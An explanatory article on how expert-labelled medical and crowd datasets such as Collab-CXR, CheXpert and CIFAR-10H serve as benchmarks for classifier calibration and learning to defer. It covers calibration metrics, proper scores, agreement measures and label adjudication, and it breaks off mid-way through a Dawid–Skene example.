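# Expert-labelled datasets as benchmarks for calibration and deferral in machine learning

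## Calibration, deferral and what a labelled dataset contributes

A classifier is a program that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label a chest X-ray "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", or a card payment "fraud" or "legitimate". Most classifiers also output a probability for each class. In medicine, fraud detection and similar fields, researchers check these outputs on datasets that specialists have labelled. Such a dataset becomes a benchmark when many groups use it to compare their systems.

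Such a benchmark can measure accuracy, but researchers also use it to test calibration and deferral. Calibration is agreement between a classifier's predicted probabilities and the observed frequencies. Deferral means handing a case to a particular person or group more likely to get it right. Both tests need a reference label, the answer that counts as correct when researchers score a classifier or a person.

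### Measuring calibration

Take all the cases to which a classifier gives an 80% probability of being positive. If the classifier is calibrated, about 80% of them are positive, and the same holds at every other level. In symbols, where f(X) is the classifier's output for a case X and Y is its reference label,

P(Y = positive | f(X) = s) = s, for every value of s.

The idea of calibration comes from weather forecasting. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a table from 1920 that sorts 123 rain forecasts by their stated probability. It rained after 8 of the 15 forecasts that gave a 40% to 49% chance of rain, or 53% of the time, so forecasts in that range were slightly too low. Calibration is a property of a long run of forecasts, so no single forecast in the table can be well or badly calibrated.

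Calibrated probabilities are useful because a decision-maker can set a threshold just from how bad each kind of error is, without tuning it by experiment. If a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, the best policy is to call a case positive only when its probability exceeds 0.8. With a miscalibrated classifier, 0.8 would be the wrong threshold.

When there are more than two classes, calibration can be defined in more than one way. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, consider only the class with the highest probability, so 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be correct. Silva Filho and colleagues point out that this is much weaker than requiring all the predicted probabilities to match the observed class frequencies, and that later researchers have not always noticed the difference.

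Analysts usually show calibration with a reliability diagram. Because two cases rarely receive exactly the same probability, the analyst sorts cases into bins of similar probability (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on) and plots the observed share of positives in each bin against the average output. For a calibrated classifier, the points lie on the diagonal. Points below it mean that the outputs were too high. The basic diagram does not show how many cases each bin holds, so a large gap may be based on only a few cases.

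Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average gap weighted by the size of the bins:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |oₘ − sₘ|

N is the number of cases, nₘ the number in bin m, oₘ the observed share of positives in that bin and sₘ the average probability there. In a worked example from Silva Filho and colleagues, 30 cases fall into five bins of 11, 7, 3, 7 and 2, and the gaps between oₘ and sₘ are 0.08, 0.08, 0.24, 0.48 and 0.05. The average gap, weighted by bin size, is about 0.19. More than half of that comes from the fourth bin, where the classifier's average probability was 0.77 but only 2 of 7 cases were positive.

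That figure treats one of the example's three classes as "positive". On the same 30 cases, averaging the error over all three classes gives 0.18, and scoring only the top predicted class, as Guo and colleagues do, gives 0.21. An ECE therefore means little unless the version and number of bins are known. Wide bins can also hide errors, because outputs that are too high and outputs that are too low cancel within a bin. A finite test set adds sampling error.

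### What the Brier score and the log score add

A more basic weakness of ECE is that it does not measure how well a classifier tells cases apart. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) gives an example with two equally common types of case, one positive 90% of the time and the other 10%. A classifier that outputs 0.5 for every case is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, because half of all cases are positive. A classifier that outputs 0.9 for the first type and 0.1 for the second also has an ECE of zero, but only this second classifier is of any use to a doctor.

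The Brier score separates them. For a yes/no label it is the average of (p − y)², where p is the probability of "positive" and y is 1 for a positive case and 0 for a negative one. Lower is better. The constant classifier scores 0.25 and the informed one 0.09, and the difference of 0.16 is what Charpentier and Fernandes Machado call information loss. (Some authors sum the squared errors over both classes, which doubles every figure, as *RCProb* (2026) notes; scores from different papers may need converting before anyone compares them.)

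The log score is the average of −log p, where p is now the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class. Machine learning papers also call it log loss, cross-entropy or negative log-likelihood. With natural logarithms, the constant classifier in the example above scores 0.69 and the informed one about 0.33.

Both are proper scoring rules: a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. For the Brier score a line of algebra is enough. If a case is positive with true probability q and the classifier outputs p, the expected penalty is

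q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not depend on p, so the penalty is smallest when p equals q and larger for any other p.

The Brier score and the log score differ in how they treat confident mistakes. A classifier that gives a probability of 0.99 to "positive" on a negative case receives a penalty of 0.98 under the Brier score and 4.6 under the log score. If the probability rises to 0.999, the Brier penalty barely changes, while the log penalty rises to 6.9. At a probability of exactly 1, the log penalty is infinite, and one such case makes the average for the whole test set infinite. The *RCProb* experiments avoid this by replacing any probability below 10⁻¹⁵ with that value, and also report the Brier score because it needs no such adjustment. The choice of score matters a good deal if the reference labels contain mistakes, because one wrong label on a case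 where the classifier was rightly certain can dominate the log score.

A proper score mixes calibration with other things, and it is possible to take it apart. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) traces the Brier score to 1950 and its now standard partition to Murphy in 1973. In the version that Charpentier and Fernandes Machado use, the expected score is the sum of three terms:

- miscalibration, the gap between the output and the true frequency among cases with that output;
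- information loss, which arises when cases with different true probabilities receive the same output;
- the uncertainty that would remain even for a perfect predictor with the same inputs.

ECE concerns only the first term. The Brier and log scores reward a classifier for reducing the first two, and the third sets a lower limit on the expected score. *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration* (2020) applies the same kind of decomposition to medical diagnosis. Silva Filho and colleagues recommend reporting ECE together with a proper score, and there seems little reason not to, since a useless classifier can easily have an ECE of zero.

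Miscalibration is also the easiest of the three terms to repair after training, and the most common repair is temperature scaling. A neural network first computes a raw score for each class and then converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the raw scores by one number, T, before the conversion. A T above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and a T below 1 makes them more extreme. The analyst picks the T that gives the best log score on labelled cases held out from training. Scaling doesn't change the order of the classes, so the classifier's choices and accuracy stay the same. When Guo and colleagues applied it to a 110-layer network that sorts photographs into 100 classes, the network's ECE fell from 16.5% to 1.3%. They suggest that the network was overconfident because a large network soon classifies nearly all its training cases correctly, after which training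 can lower the log score further only by making the probabilities more extreme. They present this as a correlation, not a proven cause. Networks still tend to be overconfident, and *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) reports that the fitted T is typically above 1.

Temperature scaling cannot give the constant classifier the information it lacks. Any flaws in the held-out labels also affect the scaled outputs, because T is chosen to make those outputs fit the labels as closely as possible.

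### From abstention to deferral

A trustworthy probability can help decide when a classifier should not answer. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish two reasons to abstain. The case may be ambiguous, so the available inputs do not settle it, or it may be unlike anything in the training data, so the classifier's output deserves little trust. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the classical approach for ambiguous cases to C. K. Chow's work in 1957.

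Chow's rule compares the expected loss from answering with the loss from abstaining. Let a wrong answer have a loss of 1, a right answer 0 and an abstention c. If the most probable class has probability p, answering has an expected loss of 1 − p, so the classifier should answer only when p is greater than 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through the case of two classes with c = 0.2. The classifier answers "positive" when the probability of the positive class is above 0.8, answers "negative" when it is below 0.2, and abstains in between. True probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision, so the rule only requires estimated probabilities to be on the correct side of each threshold.

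Coverage is the share of cases that the classifier answers itself. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if more confident answers are more often correct, also lowers the error rate on the cases that remain. Researchers often plot this error rate against coverage. Calibration matters less when a user fixes coverage in advance ("the classifier must handle 70% of the scans") and picks the threshold that achieves it. With two classes, for example, temperature scaling doesn't change the ranking of cases by confidence, so the classifier keeps the same 70% before and after. The probabilities themselves need to be accurate when the threshold is based on a cost or on a comparison with somebody else's accuracy.

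Deferral involves such a comparison. In *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know*, Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025) distinguish a system that abstains, whatever happens to the case afterwards, from one that passes the case to a human expert whose own errors count. Chow's rule assigns the same penalty c to every abstention, but the penalty for deferring should vary because an expert is better on some cases than on others.

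Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derive the ideal rule when all errors cost the same and consulting the expert is free. For a case x, with M for the expert's answer,

defer if P(M = Y | x) ≥ maxₖ P(Y = k | x).

The left-hand side is the expert's chance of being right on this case, and the right-hand side is the best possible classifier's chance. Low confidence alone is no longer enough reason to defer. If the classifier has a 60% chance of being right on a blurred scan and the radiologist only 50%, the classifier should keep the case. If the classifier has a 95% chance and the radiologist 99%, the case should go to the radiologist. Where her time has a price, one subtracts that price from the left-hand side before comparing. The expert may also have information that the classifier lacks, such as the patient's history, which is one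 reason her chance of being right is hard to predict from the image alone.

The natural measure of the result is system accuracy, the accuracy of classifier and expert together, each on the cases assigned to it:

system accuracy = coverage × (classifier's accuracy on the cases it keeps) + (1 − coverage) × (expert's accuracy on the cases it defers).

If a classifier keeps 70% of cases and is right on 95% of them, and an expert is right on 80% of the rest, their combined accuracy is 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.905, or 90.5%. Reports of combined accuracy should also give coverage, the share of cases the classifier keeps, because a system that defers every case matches the expert's accuracy but saves her no work. Learning to defer, which trains a system to assign cases to the classifier or the expert, has its own family of training losses.

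### Why deferral depends on calibration

Suppose a classifier gives each of 100 chest X-rays a 0.9 probability of showing pneumonia, and 80 of them do. The radiologist is right on 85% of such cases. A system that compares the 0.9 with 0.85 keeps all 100 and gets 80 right. If it used the correct probability of 0.8, it would defer all 100, and the radiologist would get 85 right. Miscalibration therefore results in five fewer correct diagnoses per hundred, even though the classifier's accuracy is unchanged. Temperature scaling with a temperature of about 1.6 would lower the 0.9 to 0.8 and reverse the decision.

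A calibration error harms deferral only if it changes the decision. If the radiologist were right on only 75% of these cases, 0.9 and 0.8 would lead to the same decision and the error would be harmless, but it would add just as much to the ECE. Because ECE averages over all bins, it can be low even when the bin near the expert's accuracy is miscalibrated. A good ECE is therefore weak evidence that a system will defer well.

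Perfect calibration is not enough for good deferral either. Suppose the two types of case, positive 90% and 10% of the time, also go to an expert who is right on 85% of each. The classifier that always outputs 0.5 and the one that outputs 0.9 and 0.1 both have an ECE of zero. The first defers every case, so the system is right 85% of the time, while the second keeps every case and is right 90% of the time.

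The estimate of the expert's accuracy also has to be specific to the case and, in effect, calibrated. A radiologist who averages 85% may be correct on 95% of one half of the X-rays and 75% of the other. If the system can tell the halves apart, and the classifier's true accuracy is 80% on both, it should defer only the first half. This raises expected accuracy to 87.5%, compared with 85% if it deferred every X-ray.

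### What the dataset has to contain

Testing a classifier's calibration or abstention requires only its probability and a reference label for each case, with no human involved at test time.

A deferral test needs a reference label and an expert prediction, which is the answer one particular expert gave on the same case. Mozannar and Sontag describe their data as triples of input, label and expert prediction. The label and the prediction have to come from different sources. If one radiologist's reading serves as both, she is right every time by construction, and the ideal rule defers every case to her.

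Many datasets hold only one label per case, and Ruggieri and Pugnana note that expert predictions typically exist for only a small sample. Researchers testing deferral on such data have to supply the expert predictions themselves. Mozannar and Sontag did this for chest X-rays with synthetic experts, and for everyday photographs with both synthetic experts and experts based on real people's answers.

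Researchers disagree about what the reference label represents. Some treat expert labels as imperfect reports of one true answer, others try to predict the spread of expert opinion, and others want a test that does not depend on expert opinion, such as a biopsy. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, found with human annotations that the choice of label can reverse the conclusion about whether recalibration helped. Researchers also disagree about whether the human in a deferral test should be a perfect expert, a simulated one, or a real one with prerecorded answers.

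## How expert labels are collected and disagreement is measured

Anyone building an expert-labelled dataset has to decide who labels the cases, how many people label each one, what they see and what form their answers take. These decisions limit what the dataset can test.

### Who labels, and how many label each case

The experts who label datasets can have quite different training. In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, one of the three participating radiologists was board-certified, with eight years of experience, and the other two were residents, doctors still in specialist training. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 professional radiologists as readers for Collab-CXR, a chest X-ray dataset, and took the reference labels from five chest specialists with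 at least ten years of experience. Separating the readers from the specialists who set the reference labels makes sense for a deferral benchmark, because the recorded experts should resemble the people who would receive the deferred cases, and the reference should come from a better source if one exists.

Qualified readers also differ a good deal in accuracy. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, analysed 140 of the Collab-CXR readers. Without AI help, their sensitivity (the share of positive cases that a reader calls positive) ranged from 20% to 93%, and their specificity (the share of negative cases that a reader calls negative) from 82% to 99%. Many findings are rare, so the extreme sensitivities are probably based on few positive cases. Still, the average accuracy of radiologists is a poor predictor of any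 one radiologist's accuracy.

*FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023), which introduces a fraud dataset with simulated analysts, lists three requirements for a benchmark that tests deferral to a team of experts. Each expert must have answered a sizeable number of cases, each answer must be traceable to the expert who gave it, and every expert must have answered every test case, because the system might send any case to any of them. *When More Experts Hurt* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) accordingly replaces the single expert prediction in each record with one answer from each expert.

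Few datasets meet the last requirement, because the cost grows with the number of cases times the number of experts. Routine work records usually hold one expert's answer per case. They can help train a deferral system, but they don't show what a different expert would have answered.

With a fixed budget, more labels per case mean fewer cases, and the right balance depends on the benchmark's purpose. Suppose 70% of all qualified readers would call a certain X-ray positive. If three readers label it, the observed share can only be 0, one third, two thirds or 1, and its standard error is about 26 percentage points. With 50 readers, the standard error is about 6 points. A benchmark for predicting the label distribution (the share of experts who chose each label) needs closer to 50 readers per case.

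Estimating one expert's accuracy requires many cases labelled by that person. Alves and colleagues describe a set of 1,471 tweets that 170 crowd workers labelled for hate speech, with about 10 labels per tweet and 87 tweets per worker. If a worker is right 85% of the time, an estimate of their accuracy from 87 tweets has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, or about 8 points for a type of tweet that makes up a quarter of the set. Deferral depends on how a worker's accuracy differs between types of case, so even this fairly dense labelling gives only a rough estimate of where each worker is strong.

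### What the labellers see

Analysts can measure how often experts disagree if the experts label each case without seeing one another's answers. If the experts instead discuss a case and settle on one answer, the result may be a better reference label, but the disagreement is lost unless somebody saved the first answers. *Automated Radiology Report Labeling in Chest X-Ray Pathologies* describes how two board-certified radiologists reviewed 1,000 reports from CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays, and settled their disagreements by consensus. The agreed labels can be used to score a program, but not to measure how either radiologist would have done alone.

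Those two radiologists read the reports, not the images. A label taken from a report records what the original radiologist wrote, which may omit a finding that she saw but thought unimportant. Labels taken from reports and from images can both be called "expert labels", although they measure different things.

Readers who label images may or may not see the patient's history. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of an opacity on an X-ray, which could be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough makes pneumonia more likely, and without one, cancer becomes more likely. If the reference panel sees the history and the classifier sees only the image, some of the classifier's errors are unavoidable. It can still be calibrated by giving less extreme probabilities, but it cannot be as accurate as a classifier that also has the history. Hiding the history from everyone makes the comparison of image-reading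 skill more even, but it also removes one of the main reasons for deferring to a doctor. A benchmark meant to represent clinical work should therefore record expert predictions made with the history available.

If readers also see the classifier's output, their answers cannot stand in for an unaided expert's, because some of the classifier's errors may have carried over. Most datasets avoid this problem by never showing readers AI output. Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) note in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* that CheXpert and VinDr-CXR, a Vietnamese chest X-ray dataset, contain individual human answers but none given with AI help. Those two datasets can therefore be used to test deferral to an unaided radiologist, but testing deferral to an AI-assisted radiologist would require simulated answers.

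### A label, a probability or a rating

The simplest answer an expert can give is a single label, such as "pneumonia". This is enough to measure accuracy and agreement, and to test deferral by counting right and wrong answers, but it doesn't show whether the expert was nearly certain or close to guessing.

If a radiologist gives a probability for each case, analysts can draw a reliability diagram for her and compute her Brier score, as they would for a classifier. They can also choose the threshold between "yes" and "no" afterwards. A confidence rating, say from 1 to 5, ranks cases by how sure the expert was, but a rating of 4 doesn't correspond to a fixed probability of being right. Analysts have to estimate from other cases how often that expert is right when she answers 4.

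Yes/no answers also reflect both what experts believe and how cautious they are. The Collab-CXR radiologists gave both a probability for each finding and a yes/no recommendation for treatment or follow-up. One group gave an average probability of 25% and recommended follow-up for 40% of the findings scored, while another gave an average of 24% and recommended it for 23%. The groups saw different samples from the same pool of cases, which may explain some of the gap, but it seems more likely that one group acted more readily on a suspicion. From the recommendations alone, the two groups would appear to disagree much more about what the X-rays showed than their probabilities suggest.

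People use probability scales differently, so one reader's 70% may correspond to another's 90%. To check whether this affected their results, Agarwal and colleagues recalibrated the radiologists' answers against the reference labels, and the qualitative patterns didn't change.

### Cohen's kappa

The obvious measure of agreement between two labellers is the share of cases on which they give the same answer. Some of that agreement would arise by chance, however, and when nearly all cases are negative, two people who answer "no" almost every time will agree almost every time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

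κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the labellers agreed, and pₑ is the share expected if each labeller kept their own proportion of "yes" answers but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance.

Suppose two radiologists each read 100 X-rays. Each is right on 90% of the cases with pneumonia and on 90% of those without, and their errors are independent. The table shows the expected counts when pneumonia is common and when it is rare.

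| | Pneumonia in 50 of 100 | Pneumonia in 5 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Both answer "yes" | 41 | 5 |
| Both answer "no" | 41 | 77 |
| Only the first answers "yes" | 9 | 9 |
| Only the second answers "yes" | 9 | 9 |
| Observed agreement pₒ | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Chance agreement pₑ | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Kappa | 0.64 | 0.25 |

When pneumonia is common, each radiologist answers "yes" to half of the cases, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50. Kappa is then (0.82 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.64. When pneumonia is rare, each answers "yes" to only 14 of the 100 cases. Chance agreement rises to 0.14² + 0.86² = 0.76, and kappa drops to 0.25. The radiologists are as good as before and agree as often, but the same 18 disagreements lower kappa more because chance agreement is higher.

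The drop in kappa reflects a real difference in how often the second radiologist confirms the first one's positive calls. She confirms 41 of 50 in the first column but only 5 of 14 in the second, which matters to a patient who has just received a positive reading. But comparing kappas across diseases is a poor way to judge which disease radiologists read more skilfully unless the diseases are about equally common. In Collab-CXR, the two broad findings in the main analysis are present in about 15% of cases, while the average prevalence over all findings is 1.3%. At 1.3%, the two radiologists in the example would have a kappa of about 0.08. Publishing the four counts beside kappa solves most of this problem, since readers can then work out agreement on positive and negative calls separately.

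Kappa also does not measure whether the raters are right. Two radiologists who trained together and make the same mistakes will have a higher kappa than two whose mistakes are independent. High agreement is therefore weak evidence that a reference label is correct.

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two labels per case, even where different people label different cases. Both versions need categories, so they are poorly suited to answers given as probabilities. With a threshold at 50%, answers of 49% and 51% count as a disagreement, while answers of 51% and 99% count as an agreement. The average gap between two readers' probabilities is a more sensible measure.

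### The main datasets

The table below lists seven datasets that researchers use for these tests. The last column matters most for interpreting a score, because it shows whose judgement the classifier has to match.

| Dataset | Who labelled | Cases | Labels per case | Individual answers released | Source of the reference label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collab-CXR | 227 radiologists, plus 5 for the reference | 324 chest X-rays | About 65 readings, or 16 in each condition | Yes | Average probability from the 5 chest specialists, with a threshold of 50% |
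| VinDr-CXR | 17 radiologists | 18,000 chest X-rays | 3 for training images, 5 for test images | Yes, for training images | Consensus of 5 radiologists, for test images only |
| CheXpert, expert-labelled test set | 8 radiologists | 500 chest X-ray studies | 8 | Yes | Majority vote of 5 of the 8 |
| NIH chest X-rays, re-read | 22 radiologists | 4,374 chest X-rays | Several | Yes | A separate team of 3 radiologists |
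| MiceBone | Professional annotators | 7,240 microscope images of mouse bone | Varies | Yes | The annotators' own answers, combined |
| Chaoyang | 3 pathologists | 6,160 image patches from colon slides | 3 | Yes | Test: the label all 3 gave. Training: one opinion picked at random where they differed |
| CIFAR-10H | 2,571 crowd workers, not domain experts | 10,000 everyday photographs | 47 to 63 | Yes | The class labels of the original CIFAR-10 photographs |

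The re-read NIH images come closest to the ideal for a deferral test, because the recorded experts did not supply the reference labels. Alves and colleagues describe the dataset this way and see its size as its main drawback. CheXpert also separates the two groups, with five of its eight radiologists providing the reference and the other three serving as the recorded experts. In MiceBone, an annotator's own answer can contribute to the reference used to score her, which tends to raise her score. This effect is larger when each case has fewer labels.

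Chaoyang's original test set contains only patches on which all three pathologists agreed. Each pathologist therefore counts as right on every patch, so the set cannot test deferral. It also leaves out the patches that pathologists find hard, where a calibrated classifier should be unsure. To test deferral on Chaoyang, researchers have to split the data differently.

Many deferral papers use CIFAR-10H as a source of human experts. Its labels come from crowd workers who sorted small photographs into ten familiar classes such as cats, trucks and aeroplanes. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) lists it as one of two "multi-expert" datasets and reports that each of the 2,571 participants labelled 200 of the 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set, with an average accuracy of about 95%. Recognising these classes takes no special training, so results on CIFAR-10H are poor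 evidence about radiologists or fraud analysts, whose errors have other causes.

The dataset is still valuable for studying label distributions because about 50 people labelled each image, but it records much less about each worker. Each worker saw 2% of the images, so two workers chosen at random would have only about four images in common, far too few for a kappa. The labels also cover only the CIFAR-10 test set, so there are none for training a deferral system on the other images. Bary and colleagues filled this gap by generating answers for the training images from the workers' observed error patterns, so the experts in that part of their data are simulated.

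### Collab-CXR in detail

Of the seven datasets, Collab-CXR is the most carefully documented for studying experts, and the only one that records the same kind of judgement with and without AI help. Agarwal and colleagues began with 500 patients from Stanford University's healthcare system, none of whom had earlier X-rays. They removed children and poor-quality images, leaving 324 cases. Each case has a chest X-ray and a clinical history, which includes the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

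The readers worked remotely on an interface similar to the one radiologists normally use. For each finding, they moved a slider to give the probability that it was present. The slider had six labelled ranges, from "highly unlikely" (below 10%) to "highly likely" (90% and above). For any finding they hadn't definitively ruled out, they also recommended for or against treatment or follow-up.

There were four conditions, formed by adding two kinds of information to the X-ray or leaving them out:

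| | Without clinical history | With clinical history |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI help | X-ray only | X-ray and history |
| With AI help | X-ray and AI probabilities | X-ray, history and AI probabilities |

The AI help consisted of probabilities from a neural network that was trained on the CheXpert images and had no access to the patient history. Before they started, readers saw 50 example cases with the network's output and had to answer comprehension questions correctly.

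Agarwal and colleagues assigned readers to cases in three different ways, each meant to cover a weakness in the others.

- In the first design, 159 radiologists each read 60 cases, 15 in each condition, with the order of the conditions randomised. Nobody saw a case twice, so memory could not affect the answers, but no reader's answers with and without AI help concern the same case.
- In the second, 33 radiologists from the Vietnamese hospital group Vinmec each read 60 cases under all four conditions, for 240 readings. They worked in four sessions at least two weeks apart, and each case appeared once per session under a different condition.
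- In the third, 35 radiologists each read 50 cases without AI help and then the same 50 with it. They had the clinical history for half of the cases. Here AI help always coincides with a second look at the image.

The second design left two weeks between sessions so that readers would forget the AI's earlier predictions. This seems to have worked, since their answers moved towards AI predictions shown in the current session but not towards those from an earlier one.

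The three designs produced 20,960 readings, or about 65 per case, but they provide little information about each radiologist. A radiologist in the first design read only 15 cases with the history and without AI help. If her accuracy on a finding is 85%, an estimate from 15 cases has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Because a different mix of radiologists read each image, Sun and colleagues pooled their answers into a single "meta-expert" before training a system to defer. They acknowledge that pooling hides differences between readers. It also means that the system is tested on deferring to a group, although in practice a deferred X-ray would usually go to one person.

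Randomly chosen readers in the first and third designs could earn a $120 bonus for accuracy. Their chance of earning it fell as their Brier score rose, which rewarded honest answers. The bonus made no significant difference to the estimated effects of AI help or clinical history. The readers seem to have been typical of the profession. When they had the clinical history but no AI help, they disagreed with the reference on the two main findings about 19% of the time, the same rate as the Stanford radiologists who had originally read the X-rays.

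The reference labels come from five board-certified chest specialists at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, who read all 324 cases with the clinical history. For each finding, Agarwal and colleagues averaged the five probabilities and called the case positive if the average exceeded 50%. The resulting label can differ from a majority vote. If three specialists answer 45% and two answer 90%, the average is 63% and the case is positive, although three of the five thought the finding more likely absent than present.

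Agarwal and colleagues state that "accuracy" in their paper means agreement with this panel, not with an observed truth. Many chest findings have no definitive test, and where one exists, doctors order it mainly for patients they already suspect of having the condition. The panel's labels at least cover every case, whether or not a doctor suspected the condition.

To see how much the results depended on the choice of panel, they built a second reference from the participants' answers, leaving out each radiologist's own answers when scoring that radiologist. It matches the Mount Sinai labels on the two main findings in 89% of cases, but the choice of reference greatly affects how the AI compares with the radiologists. The AI ranked cases more accurately than 78% of the radiologists when judged against the Mount Sinai labels, but only 43% when judged against the answers participants gave with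 the clinical history. The figure was 61% on only the cases where the Mount Sinai average was clearly above or below 50%.

The participants may share reading habits that the Mount Sinai specialists lack, which would give them an advantage when their peers supply the reference labels. The two groups had different ideas of what counts as an abnormal X-ray. The specialists' averaged answers classified 19% of patients as having one, compared with 51% for the participants' averaged answers. Agreement figures alone don't show which group is closer to the truth.

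## The view that experts imperfectly report one true answer

Whether a patient has a collapsed lung doesn't depend on what radiologists write about the X-ray. If two radiologists answer "yes" and a third answers "no", somebody is wrong, and on this view a benchmark should recover the truth behind their answers. The case for the view is mainly practical. A missed tumour still grows, so a classifier that repeats its labellers' oversights doesn't help patients. Doctors also need probabilities that refer to the disease. If 80% only meant that 80% of radiologists would call the case positive, a doctor would still have to find out how often radiologists are right.

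On this view, researchers can infer the true answer from several experts' fallible answers, even if nobody has observed it directly. They can count votes, have the experts discuss their disagreements, or fit a statistical model of the experts' errors.

### Majority vote

The majority-vote label is the one that most experts chose. Suppose three readers are each right on 80% of cases and make their mistakes independently. The majority is then right with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896. With five such readers, the probability is about 0.94.

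Adding readers helps much less if their errors are not independent, for example if they tend to overlook the same faint lesions. A majority vote also gives every reader equal weight, so two careless readers can outvote a careful one. The resulting label does not record the margin, so a three-to-two vote looks the same as a unanimous one.

### Adjudication

In adjudication, experts who disagree review the case again and settle on one label. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) compared adjudication with majority vote for grading diabetic retinopathy from photographs of the retina in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*. The disease damages the retina and can lead to blindness, and doctors grade it as absent, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative. Grading depends on very small features such as microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels, and earlier studies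 had found kappas of only 0.40 to 0.65 between graders.

Three retina specialists graded 1,958 photographs independently. They then reviewed every image on which they had disagreed, partly in their own time and partly in live sessions, until all three agreed. Three ophthalmologists who took no part in the adjudication graded the same photographs. The comparisons below cover the 1,813 images that were clear enough to grade.

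Adjudication changed 113 of the specialists' 1,813 majority grades, 97 of them to a more severe grade. The final labels contain 210 cases of moderate or worse disease. Individually, the specialists had found between 74% and 82% of these cases, and their majority vote had found 88%. Only adjudication found the other 25. False alarms were rare throughout, with a specificity of about 99%, so the usual mistake was to miss disease. These figures probably overstate the specialists' accuracy a little, because the specialists set the reference labels themselves. The majority vote of the ophthalmologists, who did not set the labels, found 84% of the cases.

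A retina specialist looked for the cause of each of the 193 differences between the ophthalmologists' majority grade and the adjudicated one. Missed microaneurysms accounted for 36%, image artefacts for 20%, and uncertainty over whether a spot was a microaneurysm or a haemorrhage for 16%. This is good evidence for the view that disagreement is error, because a doctor who mistook a speck of dust on the lens for a lesion would presumably accept the correction.

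The choice of label also affected how good a classifier appeared. Krause and colleagues compared three versions of a network at detecting moderate or worse disease: an earlier network, the same network given sharper images, and a new version with further improvements. They measured performance with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one.

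| Reference label | Earlier network | Earlier network, sharper images | Full new network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists' majority vote | 0.952 | 0.978 | 0.986 |
| Specialists' adjudicated grade | 0.942 | 0.960 | 0.986 |

Majority-vote labels make the earlier network look better than it was and the total improvement look smaller. The effect was larger for detecting mild or worse disease, where sharper images raised the AUC by only about 0.01 measured against the majority vote, but by 0.032 (from 0.952 to 0.984) measured against the adjudicated grade. A likely reason is that a microaneurysm may fill one pixel or less in the smaller images. Sharper images help a network find such lesions, but finding one that most of the graders missed does not improve its AUC against the majority vote.

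The choice of labels also affects measured calibration. The share of images labelled as having any retinopathy is 18.5% under adjudication and 14.6% under majority vote. A classifier perfectly calibrated to the adjudicated labels would output an average probability of 18.5%, so its ECE against the majority vote would be at least 3.9 percentage points, even though the same three specialists supplied both sets of labels.

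Adjudication corrected oversights, but it also exposed grey areas in the official definitions, such as whether an image with numerous haemorrhages counted as moderate or severe. For a related condition, swelling at the centre of the retina, some specialists had been using a wider zone than others when deciding which deposits mattered. The specialists resolved many disagreements by agreeing on more precise definitions, and all three said the result was more precise than everyday clinical practice. Some of the adjudicated grades are therefore better described as applying a newly agreed rule than as discovering a fact.

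A method of settling expert disagreement would produce a poor benchmark if only one panel could apply it. *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy* compared grades from four panels, which settled their disagreements through an online tool, with grades from a baseline adjudication procedure. The panels agreed closely with the baseline, with weighted kappas of 0.92 to 0.96 (weighted kappa penalises large differences in grade more than small ones). Adjudicated grades thus seem reproducible, though agreement does not prove them right.

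The procedure takes a lot of expert time, so Krause and colleagues adjudicated only 0.22% of their development images and used them to tune the network, not to train it. The specialists also reviewed only the images on which they had disagreed, so any image that all three had misjudged in the same way kept its wrong label.

### The Dawid–Skene model

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each expert's error rates from the experts' answers alone, even when the experts are no longer available to discuss them. Their data were five anaesthetists' ratings of the health of 45 patients before surgery, on a four-point scale. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (2020) reuses these data as an example.

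Neither the true labels nor the experts' error rates are known, but each can be estimated from the other. The method starts with a guess at the labels and uses it to estimate how often each expert was wrong. It then uses those error rates to work out the most probable label for each case, and repeats the two steps.

Suppose readers A, B and C each label 200 X-rays as positive or negative. All three agree on 90. A disagrees with the other two on 26, B on 42, and C on another 42. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose also that the majority label is positive for half of the X-rays in each of these four groups. Half of the cases then come out positive, and each reader needs only one accuracy figure.

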